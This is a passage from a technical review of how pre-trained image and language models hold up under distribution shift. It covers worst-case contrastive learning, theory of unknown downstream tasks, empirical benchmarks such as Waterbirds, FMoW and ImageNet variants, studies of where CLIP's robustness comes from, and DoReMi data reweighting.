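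Searching all pairs of transformations is impossible in practice, so the ArCL algorithm creates $m$ views of each image by applying random transformations, and uses the two views with the least similar representations as the positive pair. With four views it compares six pairs, and with eight views it compares 28. The rest of training is unchanged, so ArCL is worst-of-$k$ training applied to pairs of views.

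Zhao and colleagues bound the error from using only $m$ views by a term that shrinks like $m^{-1/d}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of transformation parameters. Halving this term takes about eight times as many views when $d = 3$ and about 1,000 times as many when $d = 10$. The guarantee is therefore useful only when there are few parameters, as with random search in general.

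To test ArCL, they pre-trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and then fitted linear classifiers on altered versions of the dataset.

| Pre-training | Original images | Greyscale | Random crops | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 88.8% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| ArCL, 8 views | 90.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 90.6% |

Accuracy also rises by about two points on the original images, so most of the gain is not specific to the shift. The accuracy gap between altered and original images shrinks noticeably only for crops, from 2.5 points to 1.9. The classifiers also trained on the altered images, which makes the test easier than one with unexpected transformations.

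Zhao and colleagues then pre-trained MoCo, another contrastive method, on ImageNet and transferred it to nine smaller datasets. After 200 passes through the data, choosing the worst pair from four views raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 72.4% with a linear classifier and from 83.0% to 85.2% with fine-tuning. Averaging the loss over all pairs of the same number of views gave results similar to those of ordinary contrastive learning and much worse than ArCL's. This suggests that ArCL's improvement came from choosing the worst pair, not just from computing more views per image than ordinary training does.

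### A worst case over later tasks

The nine datasets contain aircraft, flowers, pets and other subjects, so they change the task as well as the images. Uncertainty about the task may matter more for a pre-trained encoder, since its developers do not know what later users will want to predict. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) formulates a worst-case problem over tasks.

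A task is a function $g$ that gives the correct output for each view. Johnson and colleagues consider all tasks whose outputs change little between two views $a_1,a_2$ of the same image:

$$S_\varepsilon=\Big\{g:\;\mathbb{E}\big[(g(a_1)-g(a_2))^2\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Whoever uses the encoder will later fit a linear predictor on its $d$ outputs. The available predictors form a space $\mathcal F$ of dimension $d$, and the problem is to choose the space that works best for the worst task:

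$$\min_{\dim\mathcal F=d}\;\max_{g\in S_\varepsilon}\;\min_{\hat g\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(g(a)-\hat g(a))^2\big].$$

The solution comes from the *positive-pair kernel*,

$$K(u,v)=\frac{q(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)},$$

where $q(u,v)$ is the probability of drawing $u$ and $v$ as two views of one image, and $p(u)\,p(v)$ is the probability of drawing them independently. Johnson and colleagues show that several contrastive losses, including InfoNCE, are lowest when the learned similarity matches this kernel, for InfoNCE up to a factor that is the same for all linked views.

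The kernel's components are functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ between 0 and 1. A component with an eigenvalue near 1 hardly changes between views. Any task is a weighted sum $g=\sum_i c_if_i$, and its change between views is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(a_1)-g(a_2))^2\big]=\sum_i 2(1-\lambda_i)\,c_i^2.$$

Suppose the encoder outputs the first $d$ components. The linear predictor can then reproduce their share of the task exactly, and the error is the sum of $c_i^2$ over the rest. An opponent who may spend a total of $\varepsilon$ on change between views gets the most error from the cheapest remaining component, which is number $d+1$. The worst-case error is therefore

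$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})}.$$

Johnson and colleagues prove that no other choice of $d$ outputs has a lower worst-case error.

For example, suppose each image has a shape and a colour, each with two equally common values. Each view replaces the shape with a random one 10% of the time and the colour half the time. The eigenvalues are 1 for the constant function, $0.9^2=0.81$ for shape, $0.5^2=0.25$ for colour and about 0.20 for their combination. With $d=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best representation keeps the constant and the shape, and its worst-case error is $0.1/1.5\approx0.07$. Keeping colour instead of shape would give an error of $0.1/0.38\approx0.26$.

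The augmentation determines which tasks the guarantee covers. For example, the guarantee doesn't cover telling ripe tomatoes from green ones, which depends on colour. With outputs of 1 and −1, the output for that task changes by 1.5 between views on average, far more than the permitted 0.1. A representation of shape alone has a squared error of 1 on this task, the same as always answering zero.

Johnson and colleagues also bound the error when labels are limited. For absolute error and $n$ labelled examples, the expected excess over the best predictor is at most

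$$\frac{2dR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})}},$$

where $R$ is a sufficiently large limit on the predictor's weights. More outputs reduce the second term but require more labels to keep the first one small.

Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on two synthetic problems for which they could calculate the kernel exactly. Models with different losses and network designs recovered the kernel's main components after kernel principal component analysis, a step that standard contrastive learning omits. The match was worse with weak augmentations and with some common restrictions on the network's output. Weak augmentations also weaken the guarantee, because they leave many eigenvalues close to 1. If $\lambda_{d+1}=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case error is 50, which is too large to be useful when the outputs are 1 and −1. They cite evidence that standard augmentations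 may be in this range, where the architecture's biases matter a great deal.

### How tasks differ from shifts

Johnson and colleagues' theorem gives a precise form to premise 5 of the 2021 argument, which concerns unknown tasks. But protecting against the worst task is different from protecting against the worst shift. In their problem, the opponent changes the labelling rule while the distribution of images stays fixed, and the user trains a new predictor after learning the task. Under distribution shift, the images change while the task stays fixed, and the user must choose a predictor before the change.

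The first guarantee carries over to mild shifts, because if no image becomes more than k times as common, a fixed predictor's average error grows by at most a factor of k. Suppose the average error is 0.07 and 3% of the images are dim. If the camera is then used only at dusk, dim images become about 33 times as common, and the bound rises to 2.3, which is no longer informative. Johnson and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the same distribution of views in pre-training and later use, and they leave the effect of a shift to future work.

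Mitrovic and colleagues connect tasks and shifts under stronger assumptions. They call a more detailed version of a task a *refinement*, as classifying breeds is a refinement of telling dogs from cats. If the probability of each breed given the representation stays the same under every change of style, the probability of "dog" also stays the same, because it is the sum of the probabilities of the dog breeds. Contrastive learning treats each image as its own class, which is the finest refinement possible, so a representation that is invariant for that task is invariant for every coarser one.

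The theorem requires exact invariance under all style changes, and Mitrovic and colleagues show that minimising the contrastive loss alone does not ensure it. Their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty when views of the same image differ in how well they predict which image they came from. They acknowledge that a fixed set of augmentations cannot produce every style, so the penalty enforces invariance only to the changes those augmentations simulate.

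## How pre-trained models perform under distribution shift

A model's average accuracy under distribution shift can rise without any gain on the examples it handles worst. Suppose a shifted test set has four equally large groups, and a classifier's accuracy on them is 98%, 98%, 98% and 50%. Its average accuracy is 86%. If pre-training lifts the first three groups to 100% and leaves the fourth unchanged, the average rises to 87.5% but worst-group accuracy is still 50%. Most experiments on pre-trained models report averages, so they can show that pre-training helps under a shift, but not that it approximates worst-case robust learning.

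### Two large comparisons

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. They describe each image by attributes such as shape and colour, one of which is the label, and assume that a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs. If shape is the label, their three shifts look like this:

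- **Spurious correlation:** in training, most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red.
- **Low-data drift:** the training data contain only a handful of red shapes.
- **Unseen data shift:** the training data contain no red shapes at all.

In the test set, every combination of shape and colour is equally common. Under the first two shifts, the test set is a reweighting of the training data, like the mixtures in Group DRO. The third shift adds images that reweighting the training data cannot produce.

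Pre-training here meant training on ImageNet with its labels. It did best under low-data drift, and both it and standard augmentation were among the best methods under unseen data shift. It also helped under spurious correlation, but CycleGAN helped most. CycleGAN is a generative model that learns to change the spuriously correlated attribute, for instance by turning a red heart blue. This result agrees with Akbar and colleagues' finding that augmentation has to act on the spurious feature.

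Pre-training did not help on every dataset, and its large gains came on four datasets of simple rendered or staged objects. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, the best methods under unseen data shift were augmentation and a method that trains the representation to hide which hospital a slide came from. On iWildCam, a dataset of animals photographed by automatic cameras, a vision transformer (ViT) and a simple fully connected network did best. Results also depended on which attribute was the label. On one dataset, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when colour was the label and shape the other attribute. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

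Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, examined the kind of pre-training more closely. They fine-tuned seven pre-trained models on five shifted datasets with five training methods, producing 1,330 models in total. Three methods used ERM with different augmentations: ordinary transformations, Mixup, and a version of Mixup that gives small groups more weight. The other two were Group DRO and CORAL, which makes the features of different groups have similar means and covariances.

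The next table shows their results for ERM with ordinary augmentation. All four models use the same ViT architecture. ImageNet-1k is the usual ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k has 14 million images in about 22,000 classes. FMoW contains satellite images from five world regions. The first two columns give worst-group accuracy. The others give accuracy on slides from a new hospital, an F1 score that counts each species equally on photographs from new cameras, and average accuracy on pictures in a style left out of training.

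| Pre-training | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, ImageNet-1k | 84.7% | 36.2% | 89.9% | 34.0 | 47.5% |
| Masked prediction, ImageNet-1k | 81.7% | 39.1% | 93.7% | 28.4 | 43.6% |
| Labels, ImageNet-1k | 76.3% | 34.5% | 90.1% | 38.9 | 47.7% |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k | 88.5% | 37.9% | 93.9% | 39.0 | 47.4% |

When the models were trained on the same images, both kinds of self-supervision gave higher worst-group accuracy than labels did. But labels did better on iWildCam, where masked prediction was more than ten points behind. Liu and colleagues suggest that masked prediction suits satellite images and tissue slides because these have no single dominant object, and that recognising animals requires the higher-level features that models learn from labels.

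Pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12 points but left the results in the last two columns almost unchanged. The larger dataset has both more images and finer classes, so the comparison does not show which helped.

High worst-group accuracy was much harder to reach on FMoW than on Waterbirds. The best ERM result on Waterbirds was 92.6% for the worst group and 94.1% on average. On FMoW it was 40.2% for the worst region and 57.1% on average, and none of the pre-trained models closed the gap between regions. The African region has only 1,582 training images, compared with 34,816 for Europe.

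Two features of the design limit what these results can show about pre-training. Every model in the study started from pre-trained weights, so the results compare kinds of pre-training but don't show what pre-training itself adds. On Waterbirds, "ERM" used batches with equal numbers of examples from all four groups. Liu and colleagues quote a benchmark worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ordinary ERM, while their balanced version reached 80.7% with the same default network. Most of that difference probably comes from balancing the groups.

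Fine-tuning with Group DRO, a worst-case objective, gave mixed results. Averaged over the seven models, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 82.5% to 88.0%, but lowered the F1 score on iWildCam from 35.4 to 18.0 and accuracy on DomainNet from 45.8% to 37.8%. Liu and colleagues infer that Group DRO suits small datasets. The choice of groups may also matter. Because iWildCam has 323 camera locations, Słowik and Bottou's warning about a single very hard camera may apply.

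### Extrapolation and biased data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, ask which failures pre-training can prevent. They compare pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, using a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. When researchers plot accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data, models trained from scratch often lie close to a line, after a rescaling of both axes. If $\beta$ is the function that predicts shifted accuracy from this line, the *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

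$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big).$$

For example, if models trained from scratch with 80% accuracy on ordinary data typically reach 68% on shifted data, a pre-trained model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 72% on shifted data has an effective robustness of four percentage points.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 existing pre-trained models that had been fine-tuned on it. Some pre-trained models had high effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes, but none had more than 1.8 points of it on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image–text pairs.

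To explain the difference, they distinguish two kinds of shift. A shift is *in-support* if the training distribution could reasonably have produced every input in the shifted data, and *out-of-support* otherwise. In the terms used for uncertainty sets, an in-support shift reweights the training distribution. They expect pre-training to help only with out-of-support shifts, and prove this for logistic regression.

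Their proof rests on how gradient descent moves the weights. The gradient of the logistic loss is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Each step therefore moves the weights only in directions in which the training inputs vary. If the inputs lie in a subspace $W$ and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ converges to

$$\hat w=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

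Here $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and the second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input. Pre-training can change only this second term.

Suppose a model distinguishes dogs (positive scores) from cats (negative scores) using three features: the animal's shape, the setting, and glare from street lamps. All the training photographs show animals by day, so the glare feature is always zero and its weight never changes from its initial value. That value might be 3 with random initialization and 0 with pre-training. Let the weight on shape be 2 after training, and consider a cat at night with a shape value of −1, a glare value of 1 and a neutral setting. The randomly initialized model scores it $-2+3=1$ and classifies it as a dog, while the pre-trained model scores it −2 and classifies it as a cat. The setting does vary in the training data, so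 if 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, both models converge to the same weight on it.

The theorem does not apply directly to large networks. It requires the loss to have a minimum, but there is none when the model can classify all the training examples perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss. A network can also have many solutions that fit the training data equally well. Evidence that the theorem's conclusion holds for real models therefore has to come from experiments.

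Cohen-Wang and colleagues built four shifts from ImageNet to test the idea:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tint | in-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are rare | the other 500 are rare | in-support |
| New tint | no tint | random tint | out-of-support |
| Vertical flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

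One study compared a ViT trained from scratch with CLIP and a model pre-trained with labels, fine-tuning the two pre-trained models in several ways. Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts.

The one exception was that pre-training gave some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such a strong bias leaves so few counterexamples that the shift is almost out-of-support, and that a pre-trained model learns more from the few that remain.

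The exception may help explain Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds results. About 95% of the Waterbirds training images show a bird on its usual background, so the shift is close to out-of-support, and better pre-training could help a model learn from the 56 waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues also report plain accuracy instead of effective robustness, so the model may have gained part of the 12 points by recognising birds better in general.

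For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones. They used it to estimate how much more likely each shifted picture is under one distribution than under the other, and assigned it to the out-of-support part if

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)}<0.2.$$

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support part than on the in-support part, even after Cohen-Wang and colleagues matched the two parts for difficulty. But the in-support parts contain only 162 of ImageNet-Sketch's almost 51,000 pictures and 588 of ImageNet-R's 30,000, so the evidence on natural in-support shifts is limited. On ImageNet-V2, pre-training hardly helped on either part. The researchers think the lower accuracy there may come from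 harder examples rather than a new kind of picture.

Pre-training can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pre-trained on ImageNet remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. If tennis balls began to appear in the photographs, the pre-trained network would be less robust.

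### Removing the bias during fine-tuning

If pre-training helps with new kinds of input but doesn't correct bias, a second method is needed for the bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested such a combination on FMoW, where the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. A model has to handle the later years and also perform well in every region. They used pre-training to help with the later years. To improve performance across regions, they retrained only the network's last layer, giving all regions equal total weight. Each method raised worst-region accuracy above the level expected from models trained from scratch, and combining them raised it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if they address different failures.

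A second remedy is to replace the biased dataset with a small one that lacks the bias. In the CelebA face dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a hair-colour classifier can use sex as a clue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took pictures of women and used a generative model to change blond hair to dark and dark hair to blond, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. The resulting set pairs each original with an edited copy that differs in little except hair colour, so sex, age and hairstyle no longer predict the label.

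Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave little effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on only 64 images from the new set of edited pictures gave both high accuracy and high worst-group accuracy relative to models trained from scratch. The new set contained no men, but the pre-trained model generalized to them better than models trained from scratch did. Training on the edited pictures also made the from-scratch models more robust, but they needed far more pictures to reach a comparable accuracy.

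This method does not require a list of the spurious features, since the editing changes only the labelled feature. Such isolated edits are easier for hair colour than for the presence of a tumour. A simpler set of images of women, with equal numbers of blond and dark hair, also worked, though less well.

Fine-tuning can itself remove some of the robustness that a model had before. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reduces this loss by mixing the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

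$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

The original CLIP model ($\alpha=0$) had an accuracy of 68.3% on ImageNet and an average of 58.1% on five shifted test sets. At $\alpha=0.35$, these figures were 79.7% and 63.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, the hardest of the five sets, rose from 48.2% to 53.9%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that mixing can also help against bias, because the original model never trained on the biased dataset.

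### Does CLIP's robustness come from captions or from the data?

Ordinary ImageNet models typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about six. The smaller drop could come from CLIP's captions, its contrastive loss or its much larger set of web images, all of which distinguish it from earlier image classifiers. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

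They first compared training on captions with training on class labels, using the same pictures. For 463,622 ImageNet training images, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. They trained one network on this text with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. Under most of the shifts, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

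Fang and colleagues then trained on a more varied set of images with most of the language removed. They used 15 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They pre-trained an encoder with SimCLR on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on only the 1.7 million images whose caption named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The resulting model had effective robustness similar to CLIP's, with 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

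The evidence also counts against other explanations for CLIP's robustness. Varying the wording of the class descriptions in more than a hundred ways changed CLIP's accuracy but gave no real gain in robustness. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which is evidence against the number of images being the cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause, and that captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

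The experiments do not rule out that language contributes to robustness. The labels in the second one came from captions, so the model was still trained on information from text. In the theory of Ruan and colleagues, captions give an advantage only when the training data contain pictures from every domain. ImageNet does not meet that condition because it consists almost entirely of photographs.

### Near-copies and whole styles

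Varied training data could help because they teach generally useful features, or because they contain pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation by removing such pictures. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION, the public web collection, and added ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every web picture that was more similar to the test picture than that. The remaining web data were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet is.

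Removing the 8.3 million training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch, about 4% of the data, lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend for models trained on ImageNet, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy should reach only about 14%. The removed images therefore explain about five of the 36 percentage points between CLIP's original accuracy and this prediction. Removing the images closest to any of six test sets had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

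The deletion removed sketches that were too similar to a test sketch, but most others stayed. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset was still drawings, paintings and other renditions, so they removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of web pictures by hand, trained classifiers on them to recognise photographs and renditions, and kept only pictures that the classifiers identified with high confidence. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets.

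The next table compares CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million pictures each.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, CLIP's accuracy on them falls by more than half. Replacing some photographs with renditions restores the accuracy, as the last row shows, so the fall comes from the missing renditions rather than from some other difference between the photographs and the web sample. On most rendition test sets, the photographs-only model reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large web sample, and this ratio hardly changed between four million and 57 million pictures. The ratio might be lower without any renditions,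 because the classifier that selected the photographs had a precision of 98% in validation, so around a million of the 57 million pictures may not be photographs.

The two sets of results are compatible. CLIP does not need a near-copy of each test picture in its training data, so it seems able to combine photographs of dogs with sketches of other things, but it does need some sketches. Photographs also help a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

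This also changes how to interpret the result of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because they define extrapolation relative to the fine-tuning data. A sketch lies outside the support of ImageNet, but a model pre-trained on the web has probably seen many sketches. At least for changes of style, pre-training appears to work mainly by exposing the model to more conditions, as premise 4 of the 2021 argument assumes. The earlier warning about conditions missing from the corpus therefore still applies.

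The largest of these datasets had 57 million pictures, while commercial models train on billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger scales because the ratio was stable. Larger collections are more likely to include any given style, which would make it harder to test a model on styles it hasn't seen.

### Pre-training against a worst case

All the pre-trained models discussed so far minimised an average loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*, instead divide the pre-training task into several representative tasks and minimise the highest loss:

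$$\min_\theta\;\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\;L_k(\theta).$$

The motivating case is masked prediction on images. A model can fill in many hidden patches from patterns such as texture and so learn less about what the image shows, even though a later task may require that knowledge.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report better results on the worst later tasks for both language and images. They also show that, in some cases, the hardest later task requires fewer samples. Like the theorem of Johnson and colleagues, this approach protects against an unknown task, not a change in the inputs. It also depends on the designer's list of $K$ representative tasks, because a later task may need something that none of them requires.

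For language models, *DoReMi* (2023) uses a worst case to decide how much text to draw from each source, such as an encyclopaedia, computer code or web pages. The procedure has three steps. It first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second small model with Group DRO, treating each source as a group and measuring how much worse the model does than the reference:

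$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_i q_i\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Finally, it trains a large model with the ordinary average loss, sampling from the sources according to the weights $q$ from the second step. The reference losses are allowances like those of Słowik and Bottou. The final step replaces a worst-case problem with an average over a reweighted mixture.

The sampling weights carried over to models 30 times as large. On the Pile, a large public collection of texts, changing only these weights made training 2.6 times as fast. This speedup does not by itself show higher accuracy on a source outside the Pile, and reweighting cannot add such a source to the training data.

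### Recent encoders and their worst groups

Later encoders have done well on average measures of robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) compares an image encoder trained without human labels with the strongest publicly available encoders, by training a linear classifier on each encoder's frozen representations. DINOv3 was the most robust on the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C. So self-supervision on images alone can now compete with training on huge annotated collections under this kind of shift. But average performance over corruptions does not measure whether an encoder relies on backgrounds.

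*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) measures how much a vision transformer relies on parts of an image that are irrelevant to the label. This reliance tended to be greater for misclassified images, and the training method affected it. The paper suggests that DINO, an earlier self-supervised encoder from the same family as DINOv3, is robust because its student network learns from a teacher that mostly passes on useful features.

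Researchers still treat biased fine-tuning data as a separate problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) starts from pre-trained image and text encoders (ResNet-50 and BERT) and compares ERM with methods designed to protect the worst group, including Group DRO. On coloured digits, it evaluates only methods whose worst-group accuracy exceeds 70%, so this comparison cannot show how often worst-group methods fail.

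CLIP also still relies on backgrounds. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) ranks image patches by how well they match the text. On Waterbirds, background patches ranked above the bird in all four groups. On CelebA, the order was reversed, but the misleading clue there is the person's sex, which is visible in the face, so hiding the background would not remove it.

This matters for methods that speed up a vision transformer by discarding some image patches, which developers have usually judged by average accuracy. A method that keeps the patches that best match the text may keep the water and discard the bird. If most waterbirds are on water, average accuracy would hardly change, and the errors would fall mainly on the few waterbirds on land.
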